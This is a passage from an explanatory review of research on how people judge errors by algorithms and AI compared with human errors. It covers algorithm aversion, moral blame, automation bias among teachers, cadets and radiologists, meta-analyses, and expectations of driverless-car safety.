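Dietvorst has since proposed that people judge the machine against a performance goal. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where he works, people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough to replace it, when they should ask which of the two is better. In one experiment, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stayed with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. The Copenhagen poll fits this account. The hospital's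 own readers also missed the limit the staff set for the program, but nobody was proposing to replace the readers.

If disappointed expectations were the main cause, people should lose more confidence in a machine when it fails at something easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

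The participants did not overreact to the tool's failures. Someone who took the tool's success rate as the odds of winning and cared only about average earnings would have bid 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by six cents. The comparison is rough, because in the second part participants wrote their own instructions to the tool, so a failure could be their own fault. Everyone also saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show how much the first mistake reduces confidence.

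### Believing that machines cannot learn

People may see a person's error as a lapse but a machine's error as a permanent fault. If so, they have reason to treat the machine's error as better evidence of future performance than the person's.

Participants in the forecasting studies held a similar view. On a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), they rated learning from mistakes at 3.7 to 3.9 and getting better with practice at 3.6 to 3.9. Their belief that humans are better at learning and improving is correct for locked programs. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

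But the human forecasters hardly learned from their mistakes. In Study 2, their average error was 29.1 percentiles over the 15 practice forecasts and 28.6 over the forecasts that followed, while the model's stayed at about 22.6. Some people may prefer human judgement because they expect it to improve, but here it improved by only half a percentile, too little to close a gap that began at more than six.

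The ratings alone can't establish that this belief causes the aversion. They were an exploratory measure, and participants gave them after making their choice, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. A firmer test would change what people believe about a machine's ability to learn and measure whether they then forgive it more.

### Suspecting other machines

A machine's mistake can also damage the reputation of other machines. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in different settings. In all of them, an AI's error lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a comparable human error lowered their opinion of other people. The effect appeared to come from the belief that AI is inflexible and doesn't learn from errors. If so, the belief that AI doesn't learn makes one machine's fault seem both permanent and common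 to all such machines.

The suspicion is fair to the extent that the systems share weaknesses. Copies of the same knee program in two hospitals have all the same weaknesses, and language models from different companies have some in common. A radiologist who hears that one language model has invented a reference has good reason to check another model's references, but very little reason to doubt a program that measures bone density.

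### When large errors hurt too little

Another explanation concerns how people feel about errors of different sizes, whoever makes them, rather than what they believe about machines. *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* reports nine studies with 4,820 participants in which each additional unit of error mattered less than the one before, a pattern psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. A forecast that missed by 20 would therefore bother people less than twice as much as one that missed by 10. This pattern makes an erratic forecaster more attractive than a steady one.

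Suppose a human forecaster is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half, while an algorithm is always off by 8. Suppose also that the felt loss from an error is the square root of the error's size, a simple way to represent diminishing sensitivity.

| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0 or 20, equally likely | Always 8 |
| Average error | 10 | 8 |
| Average felt loss | ½√0 + ½√20 = 2.24 | √8 = 2.83 |

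The algorithm has the smaller average error but the larger felt loss. To match the human's felt loss, it would need an error of 5, half the human's average, since √5 is 2.24. The advantage it needs depends on how quickly sensitivity fades as errors grow. If felt loss is the error raised to some power, the human in this example looks better whenever the power is below about 0.76. The square root is a power of 0.5, and a power of 1 would mean that every unit of error counts equally.

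Consistent with this idea, people in the nine studies were also less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict, and they preferred methods whose performance varied more, other things being equal. They seemed to choose the method they thought more likely to give a nearly perfect answer. In an unpredictable field, a good algorithm often does badly by that standard because it keeps its average error low by forecasting close to the middle of the range. This usually avoids large errors but rarely gives an exactly right answer.

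This preference makes sense in a competition that rewards only exact answers, but much less sense for a drug dose, where an error of 20 units may do far more than twice the harm of an error of 10. If harm grew with the square of the error, the average harm would be 200 for the human in the example and 64 for the algorithm.

Diminishing sensitivity could lead a person to the same choice even if they had only read the error figures and never watched a mistake happen. Still, watching a forecaster err may make a perfect answer seem less likely. In Study 3b, the control group rated the likelihood of a perfect forecast on a nine-point scale at 6.1 for the model and 4.3 for themselves. Among people who had watched the model, the ratings were 4.9 and 3.7. The drop was about twice as large for the model, but its rating was still higher. So this explanation can account for some people giving up on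 the model, but not for those who chose themselves while rating the model more likely to be perfect.

### Letting people change the answer

The best-supported remedy is to give people a little control. For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept all the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. Those who could adjust each forecast changed it by less than five percentiles on average.

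In a later experiment in the same paper, about as many people chose the model whether they were allowed to adjust its forecasts a little or a lot. In another, being able to adjust the forecasts kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made a mistake. These results suggest that people mainly want to be able to step in when a forecast looks wrong.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 280 people, who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%. It also reduced the average error from 128 bicycles to 110, mainly because fewer people relied on their own guesses. The average error was 100 among participants who always saw the model's forecast and could change it freely. The model's own average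 error was about 80, so most people would have done better to leave its forecasts unchanged.

### Explanations and apologies

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and its other inputs. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Transparency may still have a small effect, but the researchers estimate that detecting one reliably would take about 1,300 participants.

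Explanations may work better after a mistake, when people want to know what went wrong. In Han and Ko's experiment, trust recovered after an explanation and may have ended higher than it began. TU Dortmund describes a 2026 experiment in which 261 people used a chatbot that failed and then tried to repair the relationship. Human-like responses and explanations restored trust about equally well, but more people kept using the chatbot after an explanation.

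An apology alone seems to do little. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises two experiments from the journal *AI & Society* (2026) in which an AI or a human expert gave several accurate estimates and then a badly wrong one. The researchers measured how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). After the error and an apology, this score fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. People's stated confidence didn't differ in this way, so a survey could have missed the harsher reaction to the AI. These figures are second-hand, from a company that sells AI consulting.

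A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance. In a weight-estimation task, an apology that blamed the information fed into the AI worked better than one that admitted the AI's own limitations. This remedy is awkward because the developer is usually responsible for that information too, and an excuse can persuade people to rely on the AI again without anyone fixing the fault. However, in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of only 37 people, participants thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted the blame.

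The best wording for a chatbot's apology may depend on the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies from chatbots. According to a summary of the paper, they generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but after a biased answer they favoured ones that acknowledged the emotional impact, and after an invented fact they had no clear preference. Preferring an apology is weaker evidence of restored confidence than taking the chatbot's advice again.

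### How much the remedies achieve

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments on interventions to reduce algorithm aversion. The overall effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, there is about a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person who received an intervention would be more accepting of the algorithm than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if the interventions had no effect. Changes to the setting in which people use the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that chance to about 65%. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two inexpensive changes: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

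These changes help when people are rejecting a machine that is better than they are, but they don't make the algorithm more accurate. Telling hospital staff how many colleagues find a program useful would raise their confidence just as much if the program had started to get worse, and might make them slower to report its mistakes.

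## How people assign blame to humans and machines

Blaming someone means holding them responsible for something they have already done, often with anger or a wish to see them punished, whereas losing confidence in them means expecting worse work in future. A radiologist can stop using an inaccurate program without blaming it for its errors, or blame a colleague for skipping a check and still trust that colleague's next reading.

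In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) found that people blamed a human more than a robot for the same act but had less confidence in the robot. Participants read about either a human cleaner or a robot that used an old national flag to clean a family's bathroom floor and then threw it away. They thought the cleaner's action was more wrong than the robot's, and they liked the cleaner less. Yet they were keener to replace the robot with a person than the cleaner with a robot.

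### The same act by a person or a machine

The flag story was one of dozens of scenarios that Hidalgo and colleagues put to 5,904 Americans online. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine acted. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read about either people or machines, and 150 to 200 participants judged each version. In most scenarios, they rated how harmful, how intentional and how morally wrong the action was.

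People judged machines more harshly than humans for accidents. In one scenario, a supermarket's vehicle swerves to avoid a falling tree, goes out of control and seriously injures a pedestrian. People judged the action more favourably when a human was driving, and more of them said they would have done the same. But they judged a human who discriminated in hiring or admissions more harshly than a machine that did so, and gave a human more credit for correcting the bias.

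### Harm and intention

To look for a pattern across the scenarios, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 27,000 responses:

W = c + B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI

W is how wrong the action seemed, from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong). H is how harmful it seemed and I is how intentional it seemed, also from 0 to 1, and c is a constant. The last term multiplies harm by intention, so it is large only when an action seems both harmful and deliberate. The researchers estimated B₁, B₂ and B₃ separately for machines and for people.

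Their estimates give the wrongness each term adds, compared with an action that seems harmless and unintended. Here the accident has maximum harm and no intention, and the deliberate wrong has maximum harm and maximum intention.

| | Harm | Intention | Harm × intention | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, machine | 0.345 | 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| Accident, person | 0.182 | 0 | 0 | 0.182 |
| Deliberate wrong, machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 | 0.480 |
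| Deliberate wrong, person | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 | 0.532 |

In an accident, intention is zero, so both terms that contain it are also zero and only harm counts. Harm adds nearly twice as much wrongness for a machine as for a person. The person loses that advantage if the act was deliberate, because intention adds 0.350 to the person's total and only 0.135 to the machine's. The intention term on its own is negative because people judge a harmless act more favorably when it was intended. The formula therefore predicts that people will judge humans more harshly than machines only when both harm and intention are high.

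Ratings of harm and intention can widen the gap further. Participants tended to rate human actions as either highly intentional or hardly intentional at all, while their ratings of machines clustered in between. A human driver could therefore be fully excused for an accident when the machine was not. In the car accidents, people rated the driverless car's action as slightly more intentional than the human's, and the same injury as slightly more harmful when the driverless car caused it.

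Hidalgo sums up the model by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. That is a useful simplification, but his Scientific American article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* goes too far in calling intent irrelevant to how people judge machines. The harm × intention term is smaller for machines than for humans, but it is well above zero. Harm also matters a great deal in how people judge humans.

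A more basic weakness of the model is that participants rated harm, intention and wrongness together, so someone who already thought an action was wrong may have rated it as more harmful for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues admit that treating harm and intention as separate inputs is a "heroic assumption". The formula also accounts for less than half of the variation in judgements (43% for machines and 48% for people).

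Whether an action was intentional doesn't show why somebody took it, because a person can deliberately take a risk for good or bad reasons. In another scenario, a tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. Either a politician or an algorithm can save half the town for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, people judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm, although they rated the two decisions as equally intentional. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that the politician got credit for trying to do the right thing, while the algorithm looked defective.

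Some independent evidence supports the idea that people care more about outcomes when a machine acts. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed participants situations in which a car had to endanger one group or another. Participants judged human drivers and self-driving cars largely alike, but they preferred more strongly that self-driving cars minimise harm.

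### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, focuses on motive. In one of the paper's studies, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Either a human recruiter or an algorithm had screened the applications and systematically given women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when the recruiter was responsible and 61 when the algorithm was.

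People also saw the recruiter as more prejudiced than the algorithm (75 against 59), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. Perceived prejudice still mattered after the researchers controlled for how intentional the discrimination seemed. In another of their studies, people were more outraged at a biased algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices. This is stronger evidence that motive matters, because the researchers varied the apparent motive.

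The finding that people feel less outrage at algorithms than at humans is fairly solid. The difference was uncertain in an initial sample of 240 (p = 0.098), so the researchers enlarged the sample, but five further studies covering race, age and gender also found less outrage at algorithms. So did a study of 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, though the gap was small (6.2 against 6.6 on a seven-point scale). That gap appeared among workers with average knowledge of AI but not among those who knew less, so ignorance of how algorithms work is unlikely to explain it.

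These results fit Hidalgo's model because discrimination resembles the deliberate wrongs in it. Qin and colleagues found that human errors, whether minor or severe, provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, which is harder to reconcile with the model. The difference was clearest among participants who thought AI had less "experience" than humans, which in this research usually means the capacity to feel. It faded among those who credited AI with more experience.

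### When a driver and a car both make a mistake

Sometimes a person and a machine share a task and both make mistakes. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked 786 Americans about cars with a main driver and a standby driver who could take over. In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course, but the standby driver took over and swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The scores below are averages of the two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100.

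| Main driver | Standby driver | Who made a mistake | Human's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Machine only | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Human | Human only | 87 | 16 |
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Both | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, regardless of which was the main driver.

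Sharing a car with a human seems to have reduced the machine's blame without adding much to the human's. In cars with two human drivers who both made mistakes, each scored about 74, much the same as a human sharing control with a machine. But in cars with two machine drivers, each machine scored about 68, well above the 53 or 57 it got alongside a human. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were probably not excusing the machine as a poor driver. Awad and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

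They see a similar reaction to the first fatal crash of a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in May 2016. According to Tesla, neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed a white lorry trailer against a bright sky, and nobody braked. The press soon focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation found no evidence of this. If people routinely react this way, a fault in the car may get too little attention whenever there is a careless driver to blame.

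### Why the findings differ

The car studies disagree less than they seem to. In Hidalgo's accidents, a tree fell or a pedestrian ran into the road, so the driver had not clearly done anything wrong, while Awad and colleagues described drivers who made mistakes. People were more forgiving of a human than a machine when bad luck caused the crash, about equally harsh when only one of them made a mistake, and harsher on the human when both did. Hidalgo's formula has no term for carelessness, which is unintended but still blameworthy. This limits how well it applies to a misread X-ray, which is usually a mistake rather than bad luck.

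Results also depend on whether people are judging the act, the person or machine that performed it, or the company behind it. When Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company, the algorithm's advantage largely disappeared. Before hearing of any discrimination, people were already more outraged at a company that let an algorithm screen applicants (24) than at one that used a human recruiter (11). After they learned of the discrimination, the scores were 65 and 60, a difference that chance could explain. Discrimination by the algorithm increased outrage by less than discrimination by the recruiter, but from a higher starting point.

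In another study, the same researchers had each participant compare two companies directly, and combined ratings of blame, punishment and anger into one score. The company with the biased algorithm scored 54 and the one with the biased recruiter scored 60. Companies also got less credit for gender equality when an algorithm had produced it.

Hidalgo and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their scenarios about offensive advertisements, people assigned more of the responsibility to the company when an AI had designed the advertisement than when a human marketer had. But Hidalgo and colleagues asked whether the marketer or the company was more responsible. This measures how people divide the blame, so the company's share could be larger even if the total blame was smaller.

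It isn't always clear whom people mean when they blame a machine. Awad and colleagues found that cars, their manufacturers and their programmers received similar blame, so some participants may have blamed the car as a stand-in for the people who made it. Others may have meant only that the car caused the death, as one might blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

Whether people seem to judge machines more harshly also depends on which reaction is measured. People usually get angry when they think somebody could have cared and did not, so they may feel less anger towards a machine even when they want it gone. The Norwegian workers were less outraged by the algorithm, but there was no significant difference in how strongly they wanted the human fired or the algorithm discarded. A hospital that counted angry complaints could therefore underestimate how many patients had lost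 confidence in its AI.

These explanations rest on comparing studies that used different stories and questions. A better test would describe one ordinary mistake, such as a missed fracture on an X-ray, and ask the same people about the mistake, the person or machine that read the X-ray, the hospital and the manufacturer, and whether they would use that person or machine again.

### The reasons patients give

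In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, some patients explain why they judge AI and doctors by different standards. The researchers interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital in February 2023, during a trial in which an AI read breast scans alongside two radiologists. The interviewer asked whether it would matter if an AI, rather than a doctor, missed signs of cancer.

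The women found a radiologist's mistake understandable because people make mistakes. Most thought that healthcare technology should not make mistakes, and questioned the point of introducing an AI that made them. Some said they would feel disappointed or cheated if it failed. A few disagreed, pointing out that neither a person nor an AI can be right every time.

Two women said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, but that an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. Their concern is the scale of the harm rather than who deserves blame, and it does not depend on expecting AI to be perfect. It would apply even to a machine with a lower error rate than the radiologist.

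The women who expected the most from the AI did not necessarily want to hold it responsible. Several thought humans should be held responsible for its mistakes, because an AI is only a tool. One said that nobody can blame the technology and that the doctor in charge is always accountable. Another, by contrast, suggested that a radiologist's mistake might be due to faulty equipment.

Sixteen women can't represent Swedish patients, especially since 63 people were invited and those who agreed mostly had high trust in healthcare. But their answers show that a patient can demand more of a machine than of a doctor and still blame the doctor when the machine fails. If patients judge this way, doctors who rely on an AI would be blamed for its mistakes as well as their own.

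## When people accept machine errors too readily

If patients blame doctors for an AI's mistakes, doctors have a strong reason to check its work. But people who check machines often accept wrong answers, sometimes while saying they distrust the machine. This seems to conflict with the claim that people always judge machines more harshly than people.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output because a machine produced it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a fracture because a program marked one on a healthy bone. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert, as when the radiologist overlooks a fracture that the program failed to mark.

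Algorithm appreciation is a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), the paper found that people preferred AI advice to human advice. Unlike automation bias, which is always a mistake, this preference is sensible if the algorithm is better.

People who accept a machine's error might have accepted the same error from a person. To establish automation bias, a study therefore has to attribute the same error to a machine for some people and to a human for others.

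### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a test with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work in their own subject, a checklist showing which of its five parts were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

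The mark was always 5, which was either too harsh or too lenient. About half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and the others saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague's mark | Average distance, AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
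|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (p = 0.69) |

When the mark was too harsh, the unfairness that remained was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. Without adjustment, the averages differed by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either way, the label accounts for a small part of the problem, since teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work still ended up well over a point from the fair mark, even with the checklist in front of them.

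When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. This result is less precise, and the data are compatible with an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the AI label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore too broad.

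Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI look competent. Their evidence is confusing, because teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so the ratings may partly reflect those choices.

On average, the teachers were somewhat reluctant to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou says that distrust didn't make them more vigilant. The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

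Each teacher marked one piece of work in a survey, and no real student's grade depended on it. The checklist also made the fair mark easy to work out. A tired teacher with many essays to mark might rely more on the AI, or might ignore it and go by experience.

The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The experiment had no human-labelled figures, so people might have been just as reluctant to correct a colleague. Still, if a hospital lets radiologists accept a program's reading with one click but asks for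 a written reason when they overrule it, they will probably miss more of its errors.

### Cadets and enemy aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

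In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model.

The study can't show what caused the cadets' advantage. Military training may have contributed, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. However, the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

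Neither group changed its answers significantly more often after advice from an AI than after advice from a human. Cadets paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, and changed their answers nearly twice as often when it had. Many participants followed bad advice, but there is little sign that they did so because it came from a machine.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because many of the apparent rejections may be cases where the cadet was already right and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of them. If it covered only trials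 in which the AI disagreed with the cadet, it would include about half as many.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Professionals can also rely on a machine too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The pooled opinion of five specialists served as the correct answer. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average.

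To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own:

L_after = b × E + d × L_own

L_own is the logarithm of the odds of disease that a radiologist would give without the AI, and L_after is the same quantity after seeing the AI's estimate. E, the AI's evidence, is the logarithm of how many times more likely that estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. If E counted only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading, the weights b and d would both be 1 for someone who used the information perfectly. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

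Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of disease, and the AI's estimate is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If all this evidence is new to the radiologist, the odds should rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If the radiologist gives the evidence a weight of only 0.26, they rise to about 1.8 to 1, or 65%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting automation neglect.

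The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined and so partly repeated what they already knew. When the AI estimated the probability of disease at between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, even though combining the two readings perfectly would have lowered them. The AI's help improved accuracy when it predicted with confidence that disease was absent and reduced accuracy when its prediction was uncertain, and these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

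A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still let it mislead them on particular patients. The experiment included no human adviser, so the radiologists might have undervalued a colleague's estimate just as much. With the AI's help, 48% of them did improve.

Other doctors have trusted an AI too much. The trade publication DHInsights describes experiments in which doctors did not notice that an AI had misclassified patients, even when they saw evidence of the errors. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it was useless. They seemed no better at spotting the AI's errors than laypeople in an earlier study.

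### What two large reviews found

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have looked for an overall preference between AI and people. One is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues. The other is by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, and concerns consumers. Both measure the preference with Cohen's d:

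d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation

The responses may be ratings of trust or liking, or choices such as whose advice to take. A positive d means people favoured the AI. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

| | *AI aversion or appreciation?* | Zehnle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 442 | 440 |
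| Participants | 82,078 | 76,142 |
| Main finding | d = 0.27 where AI seems more capable than people and personal treatment seems unnecessary; d = −0.50 elsewhere | d = −0.21 overall |
| Robots | Viewed more favourably than algorithms | Viewed much less favourably than algorithms |

These effects are small to moderate. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the AI would be more favourable than one to a human about 58% of the time when d is 0.27, 44% when it is −0.21 and 36% when it is −0.50.

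The main findings are compatible. According to MIT, people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection, but for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis they want someone who will treat them as individuals. An average across both kinds of task could easily be slightly negative, and would be a poor guide to any one task. Zehnle and colleagues estimate in their results file, *Descriptive Statistics*, that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78.

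Aversion seems to be fading. The average was −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on, although the newest studies date from 2023. In the later period, people judged AI about as competent as humans (d = 0.02), but their feelings and behaviour still slightly favoured humans. Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate measures of realism in their results file support this only weakly. Aversion was somewhat smaller when participants had money at stake or researchers measured real behaviour, but slightly larger in field experiments, and chance could explain all these differences.

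The disagreement about robots is harder to resolve. Zehnle and colleagues' average for robots was −0.83, but only 13 of their 440 results concerned robots. *The Robot Human Paradox* (Oliveira Santini, 2025) combined 147 results on robots in customer service and found that customers generally responded less well to them than to human staff. Customers responded better to robots where they might feel embarrassed, or where the service was practical rather than for pleasure. The two reviews may disagree because they included robots doing different jobs.

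Neither review can settle whether people judge machine errors more harshly, because most of the studies they combine measured general preferences, not reactions to mistakes. *AI aversion or appreciation?* includes both Logg's paper and Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, in which people gave up on a model after seeing it make mistakes.

The same caution applies to *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, in which 181 people ranked 13 ways of having their eye scans read. From the rankings, the researchers estimated how much each feature mattered:

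| Feature | Options | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%, 10% or 20% | 34.4% |
| Second reader | None, human or AI | 33.6% |
| Time to result | One, two or four days | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human or AI | 10.9% |

On average, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% raised an arrangement's score by 0.79, while replacing an AI first reader with a human raised it by 0.02. But the first reader's share of importance was 10.9%, and it would have been close to zero if every patient had been indifferent. Some patients probably preferred a human and others an AI, so their preferences cancelled out in the average, although inconsistent rankings could have the same effect. Error rates would have mattered less if the rates on offer had been closer together. The patients were choosing in advance, so the study can't show how they would feel after an AI had missed something in their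 own eye.

### When to expect harshness or leniency

How people respond to an AI's error depends largely on whether they find out about it. Participants in the forecasting experiments could not overlook a mistake, but a person checking an AI's work usually has to find it first. A radiologist could approve ten wrong readings without noticing and then lose faith in the program after hearing about the eleventh. A department can therefore suffer from both leniency and harshness, and one does not cancel out the other.

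Aversion to AI also depends on whom it is compared with. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people favoured human experts over AI (d = −0.27) but showed no preference between AI and non-experts (d = 0.01). They were also more averse to AI with extensive autonomy (d = −0.28) than with limited autonomy (d = −0.05). A program that replaces a consultant is therefore likely to face more resistance than one that advises a trainee, who may be less able to tell when it is wrong.

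Knowing about AI has no consistent effect on how much people rely on it. The teachers who felt confident with technology deferred more to the AI's harsh marks. Among the patients with macular disease, those who said they knew most about AI placed less value on having it check the results. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and followed less of its bad advice, but in the researchers' analysis, knowledge did not explain the difference. A hospital therefore can't assume that the staff who are keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its work.

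People become more lenient toward a system with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Relying more on a better system is reasonable, but it can cancel out some of the benefit. Suppose a program gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and its checkers catch 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. An improved version makes only 50 errors, but the checkers have relaxed and catch just 10, so 40 still get through. If the program later returns to making 100 errors and the checkers still catch one in five, 80 get through, twice as many as before the improvement. By then the checkers may also have lost some of their skill, and they would see few signs that anything had changed.

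## How much safer than people a machine is expected to be

A radiologist can overrule a program, but a passenger in a driverless car can do little about its mistakes. Passengers therefore have to decide before getting in whether the car is safe enough, and regulators have to decide on behalf of everyone else on the road. In surveys, most people want the car to be considerably safer than the average human driver.

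### What people say they would ride in

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) asked 4,566 Americans, across three studies, how safe a car would have to be before they would accept a ride in it. In one of the studies, a national survey of 1,745 people, half were asked about a driverless car and half about a human driver for a company such as Uber. They answered on a slider that ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents at all). Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

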